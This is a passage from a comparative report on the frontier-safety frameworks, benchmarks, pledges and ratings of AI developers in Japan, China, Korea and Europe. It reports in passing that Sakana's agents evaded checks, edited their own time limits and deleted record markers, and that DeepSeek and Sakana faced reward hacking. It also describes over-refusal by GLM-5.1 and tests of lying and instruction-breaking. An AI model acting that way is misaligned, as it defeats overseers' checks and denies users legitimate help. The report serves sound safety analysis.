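Schmidhuber joined Sakana in September 2026 as its chief scientific adviser. He wrote about self-improving machines in a 1987 thesis, more than twenty years before effective altruism emerged, and Sakana credits him with shaping both the Darwin Gödel Machine and The AI Scientist. He is also well known for his view that people shouldn't fear AI. Sakana therefore had its own reasons to study self-improvement, and its most prominent adviser on the subject is unlikely to bring EA ideas about the dangers into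 the lab.

### The Security Research Group

On 20 November 2026 Sakana announced a Security Research Group, which will study how to use AI to defend computer systems and how to keep AI itself secure and safe. Sakana AI (2026) says the group is separate from its commercial business and is meant to serve the public interest through papers, benchmarks and practical guidelines. The immediate reason is the growing number of known software flaws. Submissions to the main public register rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and Sakana suspects that AI tools may be finding many of the flaws.

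The group thinks faster repairs won't be enough because developers keep introducing the same few kinds of flaw, so it wants to prevent those flaws during design. It also wants to know whether defensive AI agents at different organisations could share what they observe, so that an attack on one hospital would quickly improve other hospitals' defences. Sakana admits that this idea is at an early stage and that it isn't settled what organisations may share, or with whose consent.

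One of the group's questions is how to check an automated repair against criteria "the automation itself cannot rewrite", and how to undo the repair quickly if it goes wrong. This question also applies to the company's own incidents, because an agent that can edit its own time limit or delete the markers in its records can rewrite such criteria. The self-improvement lab would need a good general answer as much as any security team.

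Sakana AI's Security Research Group will begin its work on AI safety with the agents that defenders use, according to *Member of Technical Staff (Security Research Group)*, the company's advertisement for senior researchers. Applicants should be able to turn a vague worry, such as whether an agent is safe to deploy, into a testable hypothesis. Useful experience includes red-teaming, controlling what an agent can access, and defending against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Those hired will also assess how attackers could misuse the group's findings.

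This could become real frontier-safety research, but in late November the group was still hiring people to decide its agenda. Sakana hasn't said that the group will review the self-improvement lab's experiments or have a say over releases such as Sawara. If the group studies other organisations' defences but not that lab's work on self-improving models, it would leave much of Sakana's own risk unexamined.

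The group takes much of its reasoning from Japanese manufacturing, including the Kano model, a quality-management tool that treats safety as something customers barely notice when it is present but strongly resent when it is missing. Because customers rarely ask for safety, designers have to make it a requirement from the start instead of inspecting for it at the end. This is one of the few safety efforts among these developers that clearly originated separately from the responsible scaling policies of 2023, though the Kano model gives companies no way to decide when a product is too dangerous to make.

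### Military and intelligence work

A week after announcing the security group, Sakana set up a subsidiary, Sakana Defense, run by Sakana co-founder Ren Ito. The subsidiary hopes to develop AI for drones and for the command systems of Japan's armed forces, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Sakana AI Sets Up Defense-Related Unit*. The parent company has also appointed a retired American admiral, Michael Rogers, and a former CIA station chief, Tom Moran, as senior advisers.

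Sakana AI says in its defence policy that it takes technical and contractual measures to prevent its products from being used to apply lethal force autonomously. This is the firmest limit the company is known to have set. However, it restricts what customers do, and a model could stay within it while helping a stranger attack a power station. Sakana explains the policy partly by Japan's constitution, which renounces war, so the limit comes from a national tradition unconnected to frontier-safety frameworks.

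Military customers may push the company towards better security, since they will want it to protect secret information and prevent its agents from exceeding their instructions. Jiji Press reports that Sakana separated the subsidiary from the parent company to keep strict control of highly classified information. Outsiders will probably learn little about any tests it runs there.

### NTT, Fujitsu and the other large companies

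No Japanese company was among the first sixteen signatories of the Seoul commitments, and none was on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a frontier-safety policy. By those two measures, Japan's developers are behind Korea's. But NTT, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Rakuten have filed reports under the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023 when Japan held the chair. Companies that take part answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers.

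Under the scheme's code of conduct, developers should consider severe risks, including whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, and whether models could copy themselves. It is unknown how the six companies responded on these points or which tests they described, so their responses can't yet count as evidence for any explanation.

Even a full set of answers would need careful reading, because a company that mentions biological weapons in its report may only be repeating the code. An answer that covered only bias, privacy and false statements would be more informative, because the company would have seen the severe risks on the list and left them out.

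### How Sakana scores

As with the other developers, the scores cover only what is public.

| Marker | Sakana AI |
|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds | None found: three kinds of failure, with no level that triggers action |
| Reported dangerous-capability evaluations | Partial: cyber scores for Fugu-Cyber, with no danger level |
| Published frontier-safety research | Partial: reports of agents evading checks, inside papers about capability |
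| Dedicated staff | Partial: a new security group, with no known say over releases |
| Outside testing before release | None found |
| Stated condition for withholding a model | None found: a limit on autonomous lethal force, which applies to uses |

The research score could reasonably be lower, because Sakana's researchers came across the misbehaviour while trying to build better agents. A safety team would have designed experiments to provoke it and measure how often it happens. Sakana's reports are still more useful to people who work on controlling AI than Naver's datasets on bias or LG's studies of image models, because they describe what an agent did when it had the chance to interfere with its own test.

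Sakana is some evidence that a company can take an interest in loss of control without ties to effective altruism. It has no known ties, and its interest seems to have come from watching its own systems cheat. It may have borrowed some language, since it writes about "aligning" AI, a term that people close to effective altruism did much to spread. But it hasn't adopted the practice of setting a limit in advance, though that would have been the easiest part to borrow from other companies.

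## What Chinese developers publish, sign and test

Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, five of China's leading model developers, have no known safety frameworks of their own. Z.ai comes closest, as it held back a model's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at hacking, and in November it helped write a guide to releasing open models. China's more thorough work on severe risk comes from state-backed laboratories, which have less to lose than companies do from publishing a bad result.

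### Z.ai's guide to releasing open models

Z.ai grew out of research at Tsinghua University and publishes the weights of its GLM models. Three people from the company wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with five from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on catastrophic AI risk. The guide sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
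|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone retrains the model to do harm | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra safeguards | Release in stages, to vetted users, or through a company's servers |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

A model's zone depends on the worst that someone could do with it after retraining. Developers should therefore try to remove the safeguards before release and measure what the altered model can do. LG's benchmark and Mistral's refusal rate don't measure this. Tse and colleagues also want lower danger levels for open models than for closed ones, which their developers can still control.

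They give no formula for setting those levels. Developers are supposed to weigh together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The last factor is hard to apply to an open model, because published weights reach every country at once and the same model could be safe enough for one society but too dangerous for another. A developer in Beijing would have to consider how hospitals with poor computer security would cope anywhere in the world.

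The guide refers developers to a framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory for the red lines themselves. Those lines cover loss of control, but the guide's own list of risks omits it because Z.ai and Concordia see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is debatable, since nobody could shut down every copy of an open model that had started to resist its users. Still, Z.ai and Concordia gave a reason for the omission, whereas Naver had dropped loss of control from its framework four months earlier without explaining why.

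The guide makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to following them. In July the Future of Life Institute had urged Z.ai to publish a full framework and explain its governance, but the guide does neither. The institute gave the same advice to Alibaba and DeepSeek. MiniMax had no framework at the end of 2025, and it is unknown whether Moonshot has one.

Concordia's role resembles SaferAI's at G42. FAR.AI, an American safety nonprofit, co-hosted one of the workshops that contributed to the guide. If Concordia's founders or funders have ties to effective altruism, the guide would be an example of the movement's ideas reaching a Chinese company through an adviser.

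### The delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and then decided it was too capable to publish immediately. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, while Z.ai took two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

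Mistral did something similar with Large 4 in October, but Z.ai did it first and gave safety as its reason for waiting. Z.ai treated its published cyber scores partly as a warning, so they come closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than Mistral's do. The scores were also partly advertising, as on the same day Z.ai launched a website where it claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws.

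The delay has the same weakness as Mistral's testing. Z.ai set its length in advance and didn't name a result that would have extended it. The partners' findings don't seem to be public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. It is unclear whether Flash went through the same checks.

### What the technical reports cover

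Z.ai's public attention to severe risk seems recent. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from six months earlier, divides its main evaluation into reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general abilities in five everyday settings. None of those headings covers weapons or cyberattacks.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's model with its predecessor on questions that need a web search, and with Google's Gemini on Chinese writing. It is unknown whether DeepSeek also tested the model for dangerous abilities. In a 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, cited by Tse and colleagues, the company did warn that better reasoning makes a model's help more practical for someone who gets past its safeguards, and that retraining an open model can weaken those safeguards further.

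In October 2026, Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking by AI agents, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task properly. Sakana's researchers had the same problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The newsletter also covered Moonshot's curbs on the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. DeepSeek and Moonshot are evidently doing some work on severe risk, though neither has tied it to a published threshold.

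The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba discloses more than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. These disclosures are useful evidence about loss of control, but they don't show whether the models could help someone make a weapon. The institute also says that the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models and the company's security team both work on safety.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that outside testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, though the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. That left time for outside testing before the weights were published, but it is unclear whether Moonshot arranged any or would have acted on the results.

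Developers outside China also report little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that open-weight developers in general say little about whether their safeguards survive tampering. Few reports mention choosing training data with safety in mind. Two that do are for FLUX, from Germany's Black Forest Labs, and Wan, Alibaba's video model.

### Pledges in Seoul and Beijing

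The Carnegie Endowment notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit. MiniMax joined later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept its promises. Mistral also broke the promise to publish a framework, so nationality is a poor explanation for this failure.

China's own industry pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, dates from December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated it, and seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek. The pledge covers red-teaming, but this may not mean testing for frontier risks. The China Media Project points to national standards that were already being prepared when the companies signed. Under those standards, red-teaming means asking a model questions to check that its answers are "safe", with the state's political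 security as the first priority. A company could pass such a check without testing whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen.

A translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists MiniMax among the many organisations that drafted a Chinese safety standard for generative AI. So some companies help write the content rules they later follow. This is real work on one kind of safety, but it is weak evidence that the companies are concerned about severe risk.

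In a second round of pledges in 2025, signatories agreed to do more to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) interprets this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is so vague that almost any test could satisfy it. DeepSeek did not join that round, according to AI Frontiers.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

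In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published China's first detailed frontier risk framework. It has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model approaching one needs stronger protection and more oversight. A red line marks an unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further development or release.

For biology, one red line is a model "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework suggests checking for this with existing benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A low score is reassuring, because a model that lacks the knowledge is unlikely to be much help. A high score is harder to interpret, because guiding a beginner through laboratory work takes more than knowing the right answers.

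The laboratory then tested models in seven areas of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that none crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyberattacks or for AI research that escapes human control. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The cyber result is now out of date, since Concordia reported in August 2026 that its own risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

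The yellow line is partly American in origin. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that set out the laboratory's approach, says the line should complement and extend policies such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. The law is the principle that safety should advance alongside capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The laboratory credits its Western source, whereas Naver's apparent borrowing from Google DeepMind has to be inferred from a number.

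Other state bodies do similar work. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents frontier-risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, examined 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine medium risk. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT anonymizes most of the detailed results it reports, so customers can't tell which company's model failed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a new version of CAICT's tests, from February 2026, that focuses much more on frontier risks.

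Official interest has limits. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank recognised loss of control as a risk but gave it medium to low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

Shanghai AI Laboratory would do better on the six markers than any of the ten companies in this comparison. It has thresholds for named risks, published test results and a continuing line of research. But it doesn't decide whether to delay DeepSeek's next model, and companies are free to ignore its framework. It is also much easier to publish a worrying result about someone else's product than about your own.

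Ownership alone doesn't explain the difference. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes DeepSeek as partially state-owned, yet DeepSeek publishes less on severe risk than Z.ai. An organisation's role seems to matter more, because a model developer, whose reputation depends on its models, has less reason to publish safety tests than a laboratory whose researchers earn their reputation from such tests.

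### How concern reached Chinese policy

Scientists and former officials did more than companies to bring concern about severe AI risk into Chinese policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) shows this in its history of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

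Its best-known figures had influence long before it existed. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about the risk from far more powerful machines. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that holds talks with American think tanks on AI and security. Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute behind ForesightSafety Bench, has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

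Singer and colleagues date the first concern among Chinese scientists to the late 2010s. In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, organised by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. That November Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, and some Chinese experts who followed these events wanted one too. Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, in response to comments by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. A month later the Communist Party's leadership adopted the goal of a supervision system for AI safety. CnAISDA debuted at the Paris summit in February 2025.

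CnAISDA is a network of existing universities, government-backed research centres and ministry research groups. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and it doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports it mainly to get a place in international discussions. At home, CnAISDA hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

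This history is evidence against the idea that concern about severe risk spreads only through effective-altruist staff and grants. Yao and Fu had their own standing and could raise the subject with ministers in a way a young engineer from a safety bootcamp couldn't. But some of the Westerners they dealt with belong to the AI-safety field effective altruists helped build, so the movement may have had an indirect influence. ALIGN in Japan had similarly mixed origins.

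The route through scientists and officials also helps explain why Chinese practice is uneven. It led to universities and state institutes, which now run tests and write thresholds. Companies mostly played a minor part, and CnAISDA has no power to make them act on what its members find.

### The ten developers side by side

The table uses Naver's 2026 scores. As before, "unknown" is a weaker claim than "none".

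| Developer | Framework with thresholds | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Frontier-safety research | Dedicated staff | Outside testing before release | Condition for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | Thin | None | Thin | Partial | Thin | None |
| LG AI Research | Thin | None | Thin | Partial | Partial | None |
| Mistral | None | Partial | Thin | Unknown | Partial | Thin |
| Aleph Alpha | None | Unknown | Thin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
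| Sakana AI | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| Z.ai | Partial | Partial | Thin | Unknown | Partial | Partial |
| DeepSeek | None | Unknown | Thin | Unknown | Thin | None |
| Alibaba | None | Partial | Unknown | Partial | Thin | None |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Thin | Unknown |
| MiniMax | None | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Thin |

No developer has thick practice on any marker. The European, Japanese and Korean companies have eight partial scores and the Chinese companies have six, but 13 of the 30 Chinese cells are unknown, compared with five of the other 30. This small lead could disappear or grow if Moonshot and MiniMax published more.

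Z.ai's scores are the most debatable. A strict marker would call both its framework and its red zone thin, because the guide is not binding. Z.ai would then look much like Mistral, with cyber scores and some outside testing but no rule of its own for withholding a model.

Chinese developers are most like the European, Japanese and Korean ones in content safety, which each developer adapts to local sensitivities. LG checks its models' answers about Korean history and North Korea, and Sakana retrains foreign models on Japanese customs. LG chose its own categories, whereas Chinese companies have to keep their models within political limits set by the state, which can punish companies that ignore them. Complying with those limits may take staff time away from work on severe risks, but it also means that Chinese companies already have people who test models before launch.

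Both groups measure cyberattack risk more than any other severe risk, probably because customers will pay for a model that finds security flaws. Mistral, Sakana and Z.ai have published cyber scores for products they wanted to sell. None of the ten developers is known to have published comparable results on biological weapons, and there is little commercial demand for a model that would do well on such a test.

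The groups differ more in how they explain themselves. Naver and LG describe their committees and review procedures at length, whereas little is public about who makes these decisions at the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute criticises Chinese developers for leaving the largest risks to government guidance, which its reviewers call "complete passivity". Mistral's chief executive has publicly argued against slowing down. Yet Z.ai, a Chinese company, answered the institute's questionnaire, while Mistral, the leading European developer, did not.

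Chinese developers differ from one another at least as much as the two groups differ. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, have both signed the Seoul commitments. Z.ai has delayed a release over a dangerous ability, but almost nothing is known about MiniMax's work on severe risk.

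## Tests, ratings and research counts on a common scale

Few published tests compare European, Japanese or Korean models with Chinese ones by the same method, and those that do mostly measure how often a model refuses a harmful request. LG's current models easily beat Chinese ones on a benchmark LG designed. Mistral's Large 3 did worse than models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba on four sets of independent benchmarks. Neither result shows whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

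### LG's safety benchmark

LG built the KGC-Safety benchmark from its risk taxonomy. Of its 2,260 questions, 904 are plain questions, 452 are designed to trick the model, 452 are longer conversations and 452 test the model in several languages. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and a model's score is its percentage of safe answers.

LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for five models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. All five reason step by step before answering.

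| Model | Universal human values | Social safety | Korean sensitivity | Future risk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE (LG) | 97.5 | 96.9 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 96.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 94.6 | 96.9 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.5 | 54.7 | 66.2 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG's earlier model) | 63.6 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 46.7 | 58.0 |

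Much of K-EXAONE's lead over the OpenAI model comes from local knowledge. Korean questions make up about a quarter of the test but account for nearly 60% of that lead. They account for much less of its lead over the Chinese models, which score lower than K-EXAONE in every column, with the widest gap on future risk.

LG's previous model, EXAONE 4.0 (bottom row), scored below both Chinese models in all four domains, and its overall score fell to 45.6 with step-by-step reasoning switched off. LG went from last to first in one generation, which is evidence against the idea that something about Korea makes its models safer than Chinese ones. A simpler explanation is that LG wrote down what it considered a safe answer and trained its next model to give such answers. Any developer could do the same with its own criteria.

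On WildJailbreak, a public test of resistance to harmful prompts, K-EXAONE scored 89.9, compared with 98.2 for gpt-oss-120b, 85.5 for Qwen3 and 79.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. K-EXAONE led Qwen3 by 30 points on LG's own test but by only about 4 on this one. These scores also call for some caution, because a model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked the answers. But EXAONE 4.0 scored only 62.8 on WildJailbreak, so LG's improvement extends beyond its own test.

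In a July 2026 comparison that averages two benchmarks, K-EXAONE 2.0 scores 94.6, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 89.0, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 71.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro Max 65.2. Such averages depend heavily on which tests go into them. Averaging WildJailbreak and KGC-Safety for the earlier models would put gpt-oss-120b first with 95.4 and K-EXAONE second with 93.0.

Ranking first on KGC-Safety can't show frontier safety, because the benchmark scores a model's answers and not its abilities. Its "future risk" column is also broader than the name suggests. LG's examples include faking digital identities and spreading distrust, and few of the benchmark's questions concern AI agents that escape human oversight.

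Another weakness of the scoring is that it ignores how serious an unsafe answer is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of similar tests, records whether each uses a fixed set of questions, a yes-or-no score and levels of severity. KGC-Safety has fixed questions and a yes-or-no score, so an unsafe answer about regional prejudice lowers a model's score as much as one about nerve agents. K-EXAONE gave about 18 unsafe answers to the 360 future-risk questions, but its score doesn't show how serious they were.

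### Independent tests of Mistral and Chinese models

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected results from four sets of benchmarks, none of which comes from a company whose model was in the comparison:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.
- AIR-Bench, also on Stanford's leaderboard, makes 5,694 requests in 314 categories of behaviour that laws or company policies forbid. The score is the proportion a model refuses.
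- TrustLLM, which 45 research institutions developed, uses more than 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests of misuse, dishonesty and harmful behaviour. It counts failures, so a lower score is better.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
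| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max preview (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |

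Mistral has the worst average in every column. The Chinese models do much better, and Alibaba's has the highest HELM Safety score. So these tests don't show a split between bad Chinese models and good models from everywhere else.

Mistral's HELM result is partly an artefact of scoring. One of the five tests, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions about stereotypes and accepts only an exact match with the expected answer. Mistral scored 0.14 on it, well below random guessing among three options, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. Gemini scored zero, but its average of 0.87 is possible only if that zero is excluded, whereas Mistral's average includes its 0.14. Without BBQ, Mistral would average about 0.81, ahead of GLM-5.1 at 0.77 and behind DeepSeek at 0.89.

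Mistral's AIR-Bench result is harder to dismiss. Large 3 refused 21% of requests in the domain that includes cyberattacks, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 78% for Alibaba and 94% for Z.ai. Mistral later claimed that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but that figure comes from a different test. If both figures are roughly right, the company changed its approach considerably in less than a year.

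A high refusal rate also has drawbacks. GLM-5.1 came first on AIR-Bench, but a model could do that by refusing everything. It came last on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that tests whether a model still helps with harmless questions that sound dangerous, scoring 0.46 against Mistral's 0.94. GLM-5.1 also did worst on SimpleSafetyTests, another HELM test, so it seems to be cautious about the wrong things some of the time, not just overcautious.

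The eight models' TrustLLM totals are close, ranging from 0.50 to 0.62, so this column has little effect on the comparison. Mistral's truthfulness score is the second highest.

### Virology, lying and vulnerable agents

The Center for AI Safety's tests come closer to frontier safety, and their separate results are more useful than the average. One gives a model expert-level virology questions that specialists think it should refuse, because the answers could help with laboratory work on dangerous viruses. The virology figures below count failures to refuse. The lying test checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, and the agent test measures how often people can make an AI agent break its instructions or leak information.

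| Model | Virology questions not refused | Lying under pressure | Agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 32.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3.6 Max preview | 99.5% | 38.5 | No result |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.4% | 15.8 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 53.8 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 9.9 | 41.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43.9% | 48.3 | 90.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3% | 17.1 | 44.5 |

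On virology, the French model and the three Chinese ones refused at practically the same rate, and Gemini refused no more often. Refusal rates among the American companies don't match their safety reputations either. The Future of Life Institute finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, yet Grok refused more often than GPT-5.5 and about as often as Claude. A refusal rate can depend on one decision about training data or on how willing a company is to inconvenience biologists, so it is poor evidence of how much safety work the company does.

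It also leaves out other protections. Anthropic and OpenAI add monitoring and filters around their most capable models, and a user who gets past the model's own refusal may still encounter them. Somebody who downloads Large 3, DeepSeek V4 or a GLM model runs it without them. Alibaba is a partial exception among the Chinese developers, since it publishes many smaller Qwen models but does not release its flagship's weights.

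The lying test is more relevant to loss of control, because a model that lies is harder to supervise. Z.ai's model did slightly better than Claude, and Mistral's did worst. Z.ai's result is the best any Chinese model has on a test close to frontier safety. It shows that the model behaves well under the kind of pressure this test applies, but not that Z.ai trained it with loss of control in mind.

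Mistral can fairly object that the comparison is out of date. Large 3 appeared in December 2025, several months before DeepSeek V4, and Large 4 has since replaced it. LG raised its own benchmark score by 38 points in one generation, so Mistral could have improved a great deal. Until somebody runs the same tests on Large 4, the results support only the conclusion that in spring 2026, Europe's leading developer had a flagship model with weaker safeguards than its main Chinese competitors.

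Naver, LG, Sakana and Aleph Alpha appear in none of these tables. Of the tests covered here, only LG's own compare a Korean model with Chinese ones, and no similar tests exist for the Japanese models. Sakana's Fugu would be hard to compare anyway, because its behaviour depends on which companies' models it passes a request to.

### Who reports dangerous-capability tests

The Future of Life Institute also examined what each company published about dangerous capabilities in its flagship model. This matches the second of the six markers better than any refusal score does.

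Reports from the leading companies show what a detailed report contains. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on three troubleshooting questions for each of 52 laboratory protocols and compared its answers with those of 12 scientists with PhDs. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get useful help from Claude Opus 4.7. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm without safeguards, and that the remaining risk was moderate or lower with them. Meta's case is the clearest of the three because it connects a result to a threshold and then to an action.

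The institute found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber risk for Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V4 or Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai said it released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gave no details. Z.ai's technical report includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test in which a model must find flaws in real open-source software. Z.ai presented this as a coding achievement and drew no conclusion about risk.

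None of the four has a public scheme that pays outsiders for finding dangerous behaviour in its models. Z.ai told the institute that it hadn't commissioned any outside testing of GLM-5 before release, and the other three didn't publicly mention any. DeepSeek's score for dangerous-capability evaluations in the ten-developer comparison can therefore change from "unknown" to "none found", at least for V4.

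The evidence for the index stops at 3 June 2026. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3 that August, and Mistral, a European one, let outsiders test Large 4 in October. Both companies could show almost no safety practice in June but had partial practice by the end of October, in each case for a model that was unusually good at hacking.

The institute's reviewers note that no company, even among the leaders, ran a controlled trial on its current flagship to test whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model than without it. Almost none gets a fully independent review of its safety tests, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay outside testers. A developer in Paris or Seoul that matched American practice would still fall short of what these reviewers want.

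### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For the index, seven reviewers read this evidence on each company and gave letter grades in six domains, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domains. On its scale, an A is 4.0, a D is 1.0 and an F is 0.

| Domain | Mistral | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Z.ai | xAI | Anthropic |
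|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | D− | C+ |
| Safety frameworks | F | F | D− | D− | D | B− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Current harms | F | D− | C− | C− | F | B− |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D− | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D− | D− | D | D | D | B+ |
| Overall score | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 2.66 |

OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The press gave the ranking among the lower companies more attention than it deserves. If five reviewers graded each domain, one reviewer who consistently gave DeepSeek a D− and Mistral an F would account for the whole difference between the two companies' scores.

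The gap between Mistral and Z.ai is larger, but most of it comes from current harms, the domain that contains the refusal benchmarks. In the three domains closest to frontier safety, the two differ only on safety frameworks, where Z.ai got a D− and Mistral an F. Z.ai has no full framework, but reviewers gave it and Alibaba some credit for signing commitments and having safety teams, though one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic". Mistral signed the Seoul commitments too, and it isn't obvious why this brought it no visible benefit.

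The institute also gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by their voluntary promises. In the December 2025 edition, it had argued that domestic rules on labelling and incident reporting give Chinese firms "stronger baseline accountability" on some indicators. In July it said that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect those rules rather than leadership by the companies. The Chinese grades therefore slightly overstate what the companies chose to do.

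Some indicators reward cooperation with the institute or agreement with a position. One is whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that didn't. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Mistral's chief executive opposes much weaker restrictions, so the company was bound to do badly on that indicator. But both indicators fall under the information-sharing grade, and changing that one grade would still leave Mistral far behind the leaders.

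Grades for existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, differ little among the companies outside the top three. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Fs in this domain to all five companies below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Six companies got an F in July, because Mistral had joined the list. Mistral's grade was the same as Meta's, although reviewers described Mistral as the most dismissive of frontier risk, referring to what its leaders say.

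### Ratings of frameworks and disclosure

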